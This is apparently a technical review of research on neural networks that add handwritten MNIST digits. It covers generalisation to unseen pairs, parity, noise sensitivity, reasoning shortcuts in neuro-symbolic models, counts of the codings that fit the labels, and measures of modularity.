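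They attribute the errors mainly to misread digits, but the sizes of the errors suggest otherwise. A misread digit usually changes the sum by several units, yet about 60% of the wrong answers were off by less than one. In the split with 43% accuracy, 91% of the answers were within one of the right sum. The network seems to have estimated the sums of unseen pairs closely but not exactly. Misreading at the rate Yadav and Bottou measured would add roughly 0.3 to the squared error but lower accuracy by less than two percentage points.

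The test images used new handwriting as well as new pairs, and there is no result for new handwriting alone. Some unknown part of the rise in squared error, from 0.066 on the training set to 0.85 on the test set, therefore comes from the handwriting. The splits were also random, so on average about eight of the ten test pairs appeared in reverse order in the training set.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, got a much worse result for single digits. They made one image of each written sum, such as "6+19", and trained networks to choose the answer from a list of classes. In one experiment they kept all doubles, such as 4+4, out of the training set and also held out other sums together with their reverses. With numbers up to 9, the network failed even when they held out only one such pair. With numbers up to 29,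 it needed to train on 86% of the images to get more than 90% of the rest right, and with numbers up to 299 it needed only 20%.

The share fell, but the number of training images rose from 774 to 18,000. The single-digit networks had fewer than 90 training images, while Bloice and colleagues used 90,000. The single-digit networks also had to pick a class, so near misses counted as errors. Either difference could explain why one group succeeded and the other failed, but nobody seems to have varied them separately.

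The gap between the two tests can be very large. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) arranged four MNIST digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Two standard image networks learned the task perfectly when the training and test sets contained the same digit combinations in different handwriting.

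The group then kept certain digits out of certain positions during training. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared in the top right, though they did appear elsewhere. Both networks still reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but their accuracy on the missing combinations fell below chance. When the pointer was 0, the right answer in training was never 1, 2 or 3, and the networks had learned to give those answers very low scores.

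Gaps in an addition table can mislead a network in the same way, and probably misled the networks that Swaroop saved partway through training. Below-chance accuracy is therefore evidence that a network has learned something, because a network that had learned nothing would score at about chance.

### Separate images and combined images

Some designs make new combinations easy by building part of the addition into the network. In 2017 Zaheer and colleagues used sums of MNIST digits to test Deep Sets, a design for inputs whose order doesn't matter. Its readout receives only the total of the encoder's codes, added entry by entry:

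answer = readout(encoder(image 1) + … + encoder(image n)).

If the encoder outputs each digit's value, the readout doesn't need to change their sum, so the model is also correct on pairs that never appeared in training. The same encoder doesn't solve the last-digit task, because the readout must turn a sum of 9 into 9, 10 into 0 and 19 into 9, and it has to learn those jumps from examples.

Tokar and Sanner (2026), in *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks*, extended the digit-sum task to the maximum, mean, mode and variance. They also replaced the plain addition of codes with a learned kind of average. A small invertible network transforms each code, the system averages the results, and the inverse transformation turns the average back into a code. On sums, the mean squared error was 5.9 for Deep Sets, 4.1 for the simpler of their two designs, and 2.9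 for the other, which also compares images in pairs. The lower errors are a little surprising, since their own theory implies that averages suit sums poorly (an average doesn't depend on how many images there are).

They then gave every design an encoder pretrained to classify MNIST digits with 98% accuracy, and kept its weights fixed. The error of Deep Sets on sums rose from 5.9 to 15.2, while the errors of the two new designs fell to 3.1 and 2.5. A classifier's codes only have to distinguish the ten digits. The code for 7 need not lie between those for 6 and 8, so a network can recognise digits well and still have codes that are hard to add.

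Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, compared networks that process images of digits separately with one that processes them together. Each input was a stack of three MNIST digits, labeled with their sum. Small digits were common in the training set and large ones were rare. Among 96,000 digit images, 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times. The researchers varied the number of training 9s. Every test example contained one 9, in new handwriting, and two digits from 0 to 4. Most of these combinations had never occurred in training.

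Three of the networks passed each image through the same encoder and combined the results at the end. One added three numbers, one took a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, and one used a small two-layer readout. A fourth network took the three images as the colour channels of a single image, so it mixed the digits from its first layer. The three networks that encoded each image separately did well on the rare 9s, and the fourth did much worse.

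A second experiment removed the new handwriting. The group took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9 and put each into exactly one training example. The test examples combined two of these same images, so the images were familiar and only the combination was new. The losses on the test examples were:

| Network | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
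|---|---|---|
| Separate, added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate, weighted sum | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate, two-layer readout | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 22.97 | 23.65 |

If the loss is the squared error, as in the paper's theory, the separate networks without weight decay were typically off by about 0.4 and the mixed one by almost 5. All four fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the difference did not show in training performance.

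Weight decay hurt performance here, although a moderate amount usually helps networks learn modular addition. A plausible reason is that a network can replace a memorised addition table with a rule, but it can't use a rule to work out that a particular Omniglot character is worth 6, so it has to remember that from a single example. Zhou and colleagues conclude that memorising rare examples helps when the network can also combine them. But their simplest network had the addition built in, so its success shows that it learned the values of the images, but not whether it could have learned to add.

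### Why the remainder is harder

Knowing one of the two digits helps predict their sum but not the sum's last digit. This matters more when the digits are pictures, because the network can't read either one at the start of training. If the network is trained to predict the full sum, learning to tell 7s from 2s in the first picture reduces the error even while the second is unreadable. If it is trained to predict only the last digit, learning this doesn't reduce the error until the network can make at least partial use of the second picture.

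The plain sum also makes gaps in the table easier to fill. The missing sum 5 + 5 lies halfway between 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 + 6 = 11. The last digits of those neighbours, 9 and 1, average 5, but the correct last digit is 0. A network that interpolates between familiar pairs, as the network of Bloice and colleagues may have done, would get the sum right and the last digit wrong.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used a simpler task, the sum modulo 2. They trained models to classify strips of MNIST digits by whether the digits' sum was odd or even. They compared a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons against several linear models, which keep a fixed set of features and learn only how to weight them. With one digit in the strip, all the models did about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear models did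 barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Small reading errors add up quickly in this task. If a network judges each digit correctly as odd or even with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets the parity of three digits right with probability

½ + ½(2q − 1)³.

An overall accuracy of 80% requires q to be about 0.92. The network may therefore have combined the digits correctly and read them poorly, or read them better and combined them imperfectly, and we can't tell which from the overall accuracy. The strips were also random, so a large training set would contain nearly all of the 1,000 possible triples. This means the result mostly measures how well the network handles new images of familiar combinations.

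The theorem in the same paper shows why partial clues matter. It concerns strings of bits (each +1 or −1), where the answer is the product of an odd number of chosen bits. Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent can learn this task when half the training examples are random and, in the other half, all the chosen bits are equal. Each chosen bit equals the answer in the second half, so it agrees with the answer in 75% of all training examples, and gradient descent can find the chosen bits one by one. Linear models can't solve the task efficiently even with this help. Random MNIST digits offer almost no such clue, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment, and the network's 80% is in that respect better than the theory guarantees.

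### Noise sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues wanted a number for how hard a rule is to learn, and borrowed noise sensitivity from the theory of functions on bits. Take a random string of n bits, x, and make a copy, y, by flipping each bit independently with probability δ. The noise sensitivity of a rule f is the probability that its answer changes:

NS(f) = P(f(x) ≠ f(y)).

For the parity of two bits, the answer changes only if exactly one bit flips. With δ = 0.1, this has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For n bits, the formula is (1 − (1 − 2δ)ⁿ)/2. The maximum of n bits behaves very differently, because it is 1 unless every bit is 0, and flipping a bit seldom matters. At δ = 0.1 the values are:

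| Rule | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.100 | 0.244 | 0.336 |
| Majority | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Maximum | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.026 |

If a rule is very sensitive to small changes in the input, a network can't do well by copying the answers to similar training examples, because those are a poor guide to new inputs.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used a version of their task with number tokens instead of images. The input was a row of eleven digits. The first digit pointed to a place in the row, and the answer combined the digits in a window that started there. They compared the sum modulo 10 with the median, the most common digit, the minimum and the maximum. The sum modulo 10 was the hardest to learn, and the only rule that became noticeably harder as the window grew. Their best network needed about 50 training examples for each possible combination of pointer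 and window.

Noise sensitivity explains why the last digit of a sum is harder to learn than a maximum, but not why it is harder than the plain sum. Changing one digit always changes both the sum and its last digit, and the last digit can't change unless the sum does, so the plain sum is at least as sensitive. The measure counts a change from 12 to 13 the same as a change from 12 to 3. The plain sum is easier because one digit already gives a partial answer and because small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, and noise sensitivity captures neither of these properties.

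Zhang and colleagues also held out combinations of digits in the same token version, and the networks did much better than in the image version. The group removed all orderings of the digits 0 and 1, or of 0, 1 and 2, from the training windows and tested only on those. They excluded runs in which training failed, and the remaining networks got every test example right. However, the test was mild because it held out at most two of the 100 possible pairs or six of the 1,000 possible triples.

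### Later work on parities and missing inputs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, provided some theoretical support for the link between noise sensitivity and difficulty. They proved a lower bound on the error of a noisy form of gradient descent when it learns rules on bits with two equally common answers. As a rule becomes more sensitive, the bound approaches the error of guessing, unless the network or the number of training steps grows to compensate. The bound matters for long strings but is too weak to rule anything out for two or three digits.

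They also studied what happens when one bit never varies in training. They hypothesized that networks tend to learn rules that multiply as few bits together as possible, and therefore behave as if the constant bit didn't matter. On parity, a network that ignores this bit is wrong every time the bit takes its other value. They proved the hypothesis for linear models, and their experiments with transformers and other networks mostly agreed with it. It offers one explanation of why networks do badly on combinations missing from the training set, although they studied only bits, not images.

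More recent work on parity also uses bits. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews this work and cites a 2022 finding by Barak and colleagues that standard networks can learn the parity of a few bits hidden among many. Their accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps, and the loss doesn't reflect the progress inside the network before the jump. However, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that networks with one hidden layer fail on long parities, with a difficulty that grows exponentially in the number of bits, so success with three digits is little evidence of success with thirty.

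In Paren's own experiments, transformers trained for a fixed number of steps sometimes did worse with more distinct examples, because they fitted the training set more slowly. Networks without attention improved steadily with more data. The two kinds of network also differed in size, learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

### What pictures make it possible to test

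A network can't be expected to add with a symbol it never saw in training, because training never adjusted that symbol's embedding. But a written number can be new and still consist of familiar digits. Liu and colleagues removed from the training data every sum that involved a number from 33 to 37 or from 62 to 68, and their network still got most of these sums right. Most of its errors were in sums where both numbers came from a missing range, and the wrong answers were usually 10 too low. For 66 + 65, it gave 121 a probability of 55% and the right answer, 131, a probability of 44%. When they removed all the numbers from 60 to 69, the network failed, presumably because it had never seen a 6 in the tens place. It had apparently learned what a digit means in each position separately, which an experiment with one token per number couldn't have shown.

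Pictures can also be ambiguous. Hoshen and Peleg added strong noise to their images, and one digit could be read as either a 5 or an 8. The network drew a blend of 8 and 1, the two digits that could result from adding 3, so the ambiguity in the input carried through the addition to the output. Symbol tasks have no natural counterpart, since a token is never a mix of two numbers.

No published study appears to have reverse-engineered a network trained on images of digits to give their sum modulo 10, as Nanda and colleagues did for a network trained on symbols. The diffusion model of Kim and colleagues comes closest, but it adds letters modulo 23 and has to draw its answer. Hoshen and Peleg examined mainly the weights used to read and draw the digits, and the other experiments in this section report only accuracy or loss. It is therefore still unknown whether a network that learns to give the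 last digit of a sum from handwritten digits places the digits on circles or adds them some other way.

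## How much a sum label reveals about the digits

An image network's answers alone limit what its encoder can have learned, whether or not it places the digits on circles. One digit gives no information about the last digit of a sum, so a single labelled example doesn't narrow down which digit either image shows. A network can learn about the digits only because the same digits recur in many pairs. Must a network that gets every pair right tell the ten digits apart, and must it also name them correctly?

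### A learned encoder and a fixed rule

The standard test case is MNIST-Addition, which Manhaeve and colleagues used in 2018 for their system DeepProbLog. Its encoder outputs ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. The researchers supply the adding rule in advance, so only the encoder has to learn. The system calculates the probability of a sum by adding the probabilities of all digit pairs with that sum. Suppose the encoder gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 2, and gives the second a 100% chance of being a 5. Then 12 gets a probability of 90% and 7 gets 10%. Training makes the correct sum more probable without using any labels for the digits.

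Only the addition rule ties the encoder's ten outputs to digits. In a reasoning shortcut, the encoder assigns the wrong meanings to its outputs but the final answers are still right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the encoder in an ambulance that may ignore red lights.

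### Counting the readings that fit

The counts below for modulus 10 come from arithmetic, not experiments. They assume that the encoder gives all images of the same digit the same code from 0 to 9, that every pair occurs in training, and that every answer is right. The notation f(a) means the code of digit a.

When both images share one encoder f and the label is the plain sum, fitting the labels requires f(a) + f(b) = a + b for every pair of digits. When the two digits are equal, this becomes f(a) + f(a) = 2a, so f(a) = a and the encoder must assign every digit its true value. Marconato and colleagues give the same argument.

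Sum labels still determine the code for every digit when each position has its own encoder, f or g. If f(a) + g(b) = a + b for every pair, then f(a) − a = b − g(b). The left side doesn't depend on b and the right side doesn't depend on a, so both equal some constant c. Codes run from 0 to 9, and f(a) = a + c, so a positive c would give the digit 9 a code above 9 and a negative c would give the digit 0 a code below 0. Therefore c is 0, and both encoders map each digit to itself.

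Sums modulo 10 wrap around from 9 to 0, so there is no smallest or largest sum to identify the digits. With a shared encoder f, pairs of equal digits require only that 2f(a) and 2a have the same last digit, so f(a) can be a or a + 5. The shift must be the same for all ten digits, because shifting only one digit of a pair would put the answer off by 5. The two solutions are therefore the true digits and every digit shifted by 5. In the shifted solution, the encoder reads a 7 as a 2 and a 5 as a 0, and 2 + 0 still gives the right answer, 2. With separate encoders there are ten solutions, because one encoder can shift its digits up by any amount if the other shifts its digits down by the same amount. If the first shifts up by 3 and the second down by 3, they read 7 as 0 and 5 as 2, which also gives 2.

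The shift by 5 works for a shared encoder only because 10 is even. With an odd modulus such as 113, only the true numbers fit the sum labels. Adding a third image would also rule out the shift at modulus 10, since three shifts of 5 add up to 15 and change the last digit.

Training doesn't favour the true digits over a permitted shift. If the encoder's ten outputs start with random weights drawn in the same way, shifting their names by 5 changes neither the odds of any starting point nor the loss. About half of the runs that learn the last-digit task with a shared encoder should therefore misname every digit, and nine in ten should with separate encoders. The encoder also can't solve the task by splitting its probability between the true digits and the shifted ones. If it splits evenly between 7 and 2 for the first image and between 5 and 0 for the second, the fixed rule gives the answers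 2 and 7 equal probability, though only one can be correct.

The encoder has far more freedom if it processes both images together, because it can output any pair of codes that gives the right answer, such as 6 and 6 for a 7 and a 5. At modulus 10, each of the 100 input pairs has ten permitted outputs, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ solutions. For the plain sum, Marconato and colleagues multiply together a factor of nⁿ for each sum that n digit pairs produce, which gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ solutions.

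### When the readout also has to learn

Many of the image networks in the previous section also had to learn to add. If the readout can learn any table from pairs of codes to answers, the shared encoder can assign the ten codes to the digits in any order, and the readout learns the addition table with its rows and columns renamed. This allows 10! = 3,628,800 codings.

None of these codings gives two digits the same code. If 2 and 7 shared a code, the network would give the same answer to 2 + 0 and 7 + 0, although the right answers are 2 and 7. A perfect last-digit network whose readout receives only the codes must therefore give each of the ten digits a different code, whichever codes it uses.

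Predicting the parity of the sum requires much less information about the digits. Parity depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, so the encoder can merge any digits within either group. About 834 million codings fit the parity labels, and only 0.4% of them keep all ten digits distinct.

| Answer to predict | Readout | Encoder | Codings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | fixed | shared or separate | 1 |
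| Last digit | fixed | shared | 2 |
| Last digit | fixed | separate | 10 |
| Last digit | fixed | both images together | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Last digit | learned | shared | 3,628,800 |
| Parity of the sum | fixed | shared | 19,531,250 |
| Parity of the sum | learned | shared | about 834 million |

The parity counts can be checked against Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, who used software to count shortcuts for smaller sets of digits. With a fixed rule, their software found 11 for three digits and 63 for four. The method behind the table above gives 6 and 32 solutions, including the correct one. Doubling these and subtracting the correct solution gives 11 and 63, and their approximate counts for up to eight digits fit the same pattern. The software probably also counts readings that swap the two images,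 which a sum can't detect. (The paper's text assigns the four-digit count to the range 0 to 4, which has five digits.)

When the readout is also learned, the number of solutions for four digits rises to about 111,000. Most of these differ only in table entries that the network never uses. Without those duplicates, there are about 127.

Bortolotti and colleagues don't count a one-to-one renaming of the digits as a shortcut if the readout undoes it. By that definition, all 3,628,800 codings for the last-digit task are correct, and the task has no shortcuts when a shared encoder is trained on every pair.

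### Missing pairs

The sums of all 100 digit pairs constrain the digits' values relative to one another, and leaving out pairs can weaken those constraints. Marconato and colleagues tested this with MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of plain addition with only 16 of the 100 pairs. Even digits are paired only with even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) and odd digits only with odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9), with each pair appearing in both orders.

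The even digits form a chain, 0–6–4–8–2, in which every two neighbours have a known sum. The code for 4 determines the other four, and it can be any digit from 4 to 9. The odd digits also have six options, which makes 36 combinations, including the true digits. The paper gives 7 × 7 = 49, but the equations it prints allow only 36. One of the 36 is the shift by 5 from the last-digit task. Like the others, it gets all sixteen sums right. For example, the encoder maps 4 to 9 and 6 to 1, and 9 + 1 is still 10.

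The group trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on these pairs, all with a shared encoder. Semantic Loss adds a penalty for codes that break the rule and learns a separate layer for the answers. Logic Tensor Networks express the rule in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. The group measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 100. Over ten runs, the average scores for the sums were 85 for DeepProbLog, 99 for Semantic Loss and 98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but none scored above 0.3 for the digits.

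Leaving out many pairs doesn't always create this much ambiguity. With a fixed last-digit rule and a shared encoder, the ten pairs 0 + 0 through 0 + 9 reduce the possibilities to two. The pair 0 + 0 narrows the code for 0 to 0 or 5, and each of the other pairs then fixes one more digit. The sixteen pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd would leave 100 possibilities at modulus 10, because nothing links the odd digits to the even ones. Whether the digits can be identified depends on which pairs are present, and you can't tell that from coverage alone. A learned readout needs more pairs because it also has to learn which label goes with each pair of codes.

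### Merged digits in the parity task

Bortolotti and colleagues compared plain addition with MNIST-SumParity, in which the answer is whether the sum is odd or even. The training sets contained every pair. All the systems processed the two images separately with the same encoder, and all except DeepProbLog had to learn the readout. Before scoring the digits, the group matched each code to the digit it fitted best, so a mere renaming wouldn't count as an error. The table shows average F1 scores over five seeds, again out of 100:

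| System | Plain sum: answers | Plain sum: digits | Parity: answers | Parity: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, fixed rule | 98 | 99 | 99 | 43 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 98 | 99 | 90 | 9 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 94 | 7 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilities | 91 | 92 | 99 | 7 |

The concept bottleneck network passes its codes to a simple learned readout, and Deep Symbolic Learning learns a table of answers. The original Deep Symbolic Learning uses fuzzy logic, which the variant in the last row replaces with probabilities.

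The scores of 7 match what an encoder would get if it used one code for all the even digits and another for all the odd ones. Each code would match one digit and wrongly include four others, giving an average F1 score of 6.7 over the ten digits. The group's separate measure of merging was 0.80 for both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning, which is also the value for an encoder that uses two of its ten codes.

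Only 90 of the 834 million permitted codings use just two codes, yet these systems seem to have learned one of those 90 in nearly every run. The number of permitted solutions is therefore a poor guide to which ones training will reach. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging to a bias towards simple solutions.

Merging can also distort the rule that the readout learns. In another experiment, the group left out all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A concept bottleneck network scored 99 on the familiar pairs and 1 on the missing ones. This could happen if the network coded even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracted the second code from the first. The familiar pairs would give the correct 0 or 1, but a missing pair would give −1. As in the pointer task of Zhang and colleagues, a score far below chance suggests that the network learned a definite rule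 that fails on the missing pairs.

Plain addition shows how far the counting argument depends on its assumptions. The concept bottleneck network in the table was trained with an extra term, described below, that encourages a network to use all its codes. Without that term, the network still scored 98 on the sums but only 74 on the digits, and its learned readout scored 37 when tested on the true digits. The theorem that rules out shortcuts on this task assumes that the network gains nothing by spreading its probability over several codes. If it does gain from this, it could represent a digit by a mixture of codes. This may have happened here, and ordinary networks have even more room to do it because their internal codes are lists of continuous values.

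### Errors that the answer hides

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, preprint, August 2026) examines a smaller kind of shortcut, in which a model misreads the digits in a pair of images but still gives the right answer. Xu trained models on MNIST arithmetic tasks, with ten seeds per task, and found 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, an average of 9.4 per seed. All of them occurred when the correct product was 0. Any digit times 0 is 0, so a model can misread the other digit without affecting the answer.

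Xu had predicted this location from the symmetries of the rule. None of the 94 errors occurred at the 48 other answers where, according to the theory, all the alternative readings are equivalent under a renaming of the digits. There were also none at twelve answers where the theory allowed alternative readings that the models could have produced. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors moved accordingly. Models with a separate encoder for each position made 101 errors, again all at the same answer.

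Xu simulated independent misreadings at each model's own error rates to separate the effect of training from that of the arithmetic. The simulated errors also fell on the product of 0, but there were only 6.2 per seed, and the trained models made more of these errors than their simulations did in all ten runs. The arithmetic therefore explains where the errors occur, but training seems to make them more frequent than they would be by chance.

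These are occasional errors on individual image pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would lead to the true digits or the shift by 5. It does suggest a difference between multiplication and addition. In the last-digit task, misreading only one digit always changes the answer, so the answer stays correct only if the model also misreads the other digit by an amount that cancels the first error.

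### What removes the shortcuts

Sharing one encoder between the images was enough to prevent shortcuts when the training set contained every pair. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on plain addition until they had 30 nearly perfect systems of each type. When the encoder processed both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog systems learned a shortcut, as did 83% of those with Semantic Loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks. When it processed each image separately, none did. For the parity of three bits, the share similarly fell from 100% to zero. This agrees with the derivation, because flipping all three bits changes their parity. For the last digit of the sum of two images, sharing the encoder should reduce the possibilities from ten to two, so one shortcut would remain.

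Labels for a few digits can remove the remaining ambiguity in principle. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling the images of 4 and 9 fixes both chains and leaves only the true digits. In practice this did little by itself:

| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
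| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The table gives F1 scores for the digits. The entropy term encourages the encoder to use all ten codes about equally often. The reconstruction term trains the system to redraw the image from its code and some information about the handwriting, which discourages it from giving different digits the same code. With labels alone, DeepProbLog didn't classify 4 and 9 correctly in the run the group examined. Even when a proof shows that only one perfect solution remains, training may not find it.

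Training on a second task worked better. Marconato and colleagues used only three digit pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Their sums, 1, 2 and 4, also fit if the encoder reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Their products rule this out, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1, which is 1 instead of 0. The products alone don't determine how the encoder reads 2, which appears only in a product with 0. With sums alone, all three systems scored about zero on the digits. They scored between 38 and 78 with products alone, and at least 98 with both tasks.

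An extra task has to distinguish digits that the original task leaves ambiguous. For a last-digit network with a fixed rule and a shared encoder, predicting whether the first digit is odd would be enough, because the shift by 5 turns every odd digit into an even one. Predicting the parity of the sum would add no information, since the last digit already determines it.

The remedies helped less on the parity task when the readout was also trained. Bortolotti and colleagues found that labelling more digits helped, but adding the entropy and reconstruction terms did not further improve the digits or the learned rule. Contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give altered copies of an image similar codes, did reduce merging.

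### Reading digits off a network that gets the sums right

High accuracy on the last-digit task is better evidence that a network distinguishes the digits than high accuracy on parity, but neither shows which code stands for which digit. If the network answers every pair correctly and its encoder uses ten distinct codes, a researcher can match the codes to digits after training with one labelled image, whether the readout is fixed or learned. For example, if the labelled image shows a 7 and the network answers 2 when it is paired with another image, the other image must show a 5, so its code stands for 5. Pairing the labelled image with images of the remaining digits identifies the other codes in the same way. After parity training, labelling may not identify every digit, because an encoder that gives 3 and 7 the same code has discarded the difference between them.

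High confidence doesn't show that the network has identified the digits correctly, either. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note that models with reasoning shortcuts can be confident about wrong concepts even when their final answers are accurate. An encoder that shifts every digit by 5 could call every 7 a 2 with near certainty.

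The gap between answers and concepts also appears outside arithmetic. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose driving actions from real road scenes through 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the light is red. Without concept labels, it scored 71 on the actions and 39 on the concepts. With labels, the concept score rose to 61 while the action score fell to 68, so choosing the model by its action score would have selected the one with the lower concept score.

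## Whether networks give each digit its own part

A network can add two digits correctly, and even tell all ten digits apart, without having a part devoted to either digit in the sum. Two-digit tasks are useful for studying this because researchers know the natural sub-tasks in advance (reading the first digit, reading the second and combining them) and can check whether a network has separated them.

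Researchers who have studied the question agree that ordinary training doesn't reliably give each digit its own part of the network. Whether this happens depends on how tightly the network is constrained, what the task requires and how the researchers measure it. They often call a network with separate parts "modular", a term unrelated to the modulus in arithmetic. Even a part that handles only one digit may assign it the wrong label, as with the encoder that shifts every digit by 5.

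### Wiring and function

A network's parts can be separate in wiring, meaning that most connections run within groups of neurons and few run between them. They can also be separate in function, meaning that each group serves its own sub-task, which is called specialisation. Neither kind of separation guarantees the other, because a few connections between two groups can carry a lot of information, and a neuron connected to everything can still respond to only one digit.

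The usual measure of separate wiring is Q, the share of connections that lie inside groups of neurons minus the share expected by chance. This baseline places the connections at random but keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections the same.

Take four neurons in two groups of two. Each neuron connects to both neurons in its own group, itself included, which makes eight connections. Now add one connection from each group to the other. Eight of the ten connections lie inside groups, a share of 0.8. Each group sends half of all the connections and receives half, so random placement would put ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5 of them inside groups. Q is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Without the two cross-connections Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups, and with all eight possible cross-connections it would be 0. For two equal groups that are fully connected inside, Béna and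 Goodman derive

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p),

where p is the share of possible cross-connections that exist. In the example p is ¼, which again gives 0.3.

Q can be computed from a wiring diagram, but measuring specialisation requires a test of what each group does. Béna and Goodman test each half of a network on its own digit and on the other half's digit, and combine the two results:

specialisation = (own − other)/(own + other).

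A score of 0 means that the half does equally well on both digits, and 1 means that it never gets the other digit right. Suppose a half names its own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 20% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing a digit when only its parity is known. Its score is (0.95 − 0.20)/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.65.

### How few connections it takes

Béna and Goodman's network had two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received one MNIST digit for five time steps and was recurrent, meaning its neurons fed their outputs back to one another at every step. The network had to return the first digit if both digits were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. For 7 and 5 the answer is 7, and for 7 and 4 it is 4. The paper's equation swaps the two cases, which makes no difference to the experiment. The final answer came from the half whose top-scoring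 digit had the higher score.

This task makes it easy for the halves to specialise, because each half can identify its own digit and needs only one bit of information about the other digit, whether it is odd or even. Béna and Goodman left out pairs of equal digits, where either digit would be the right answer, and ten other pairs to keep the two cases equally common.

They then varied the number of cross-connections from one in each direction to all 10,000, with ten repeats, and measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained a readout through the five-neuron bottleneck described earlier. Second, they searched for the 5% of weights that worked best for identifying one digit and counted how many lay in each half. Third, they measured how similar a half's activity stayed when one digit was held fixed and the other varied.

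Sparser cross-connections led to more specialisation by all three measures, but mostly when very few connections remained. The readout and activity measures began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, which corresponds to fewer than 100 connections in each direction and a Q above 0.49. The weight measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q passed 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, where each half sends about 1,760 connections to the other, the halves showed little or no specialisation. A neuroscientist who found a Q of 0.35 in a map of brain connections therefore couldn't conclude that the two groups do different jobs.

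It is reassuring that three quite different measures agree, since each has its own weaknesses. The first two depend on choices about how to retrain or search. A half that identifies both digits perfectly also scores 0, the same as a half that identifies neither, so Béna and Goodman checked the underlying results to tell these cases apart.

They also suggest that the thresholds may be so extreme because only one bit has to pass between the halves. Sums would require more. To give the last digit of 7 + 5, the half that receives the 7 would normally need to get the 5 from the other half, so it would end up holding both digits. It would then score low on specialisation even if it had read only its own image. The measure can't be used for sums without a way to distinguish whether a half got a digit from an image or from the other half.

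Béna and Goodman (2025) again found, across several network designs, that separate wiring doesn't guarantee specialisation in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Specialisation appeared only when the features of the input were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were tight. It also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the parts and how much could pass. A single score for a finished network can therefore miss a change such as one half handling only its own digit at first and both digits later.

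### Two additions, two sets of weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguished two properties that one might want from a network: using different weights for different operations, and reusing the same weights when it repeats an operation.

They freeze the weights of a trained network, choose a sub-task, and train a mask that specifies whether to keep or remove each weight. The training rewards good performance on the sub-task and penalises keeping weights, so the mask should keep only the weights that the sub-task needs. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps all the others.

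For the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the layers next to the input and output than in the hidden layers, so the networks separated the operations to some extent. With the addition mask in place, a feedforward network (one without recurrence) tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

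For the second property, the networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs but used the same operation on the same range of numbers, so a network could have used one part to compute both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs, where chance is 1%. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network.

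| Weights kept | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All but the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All but the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

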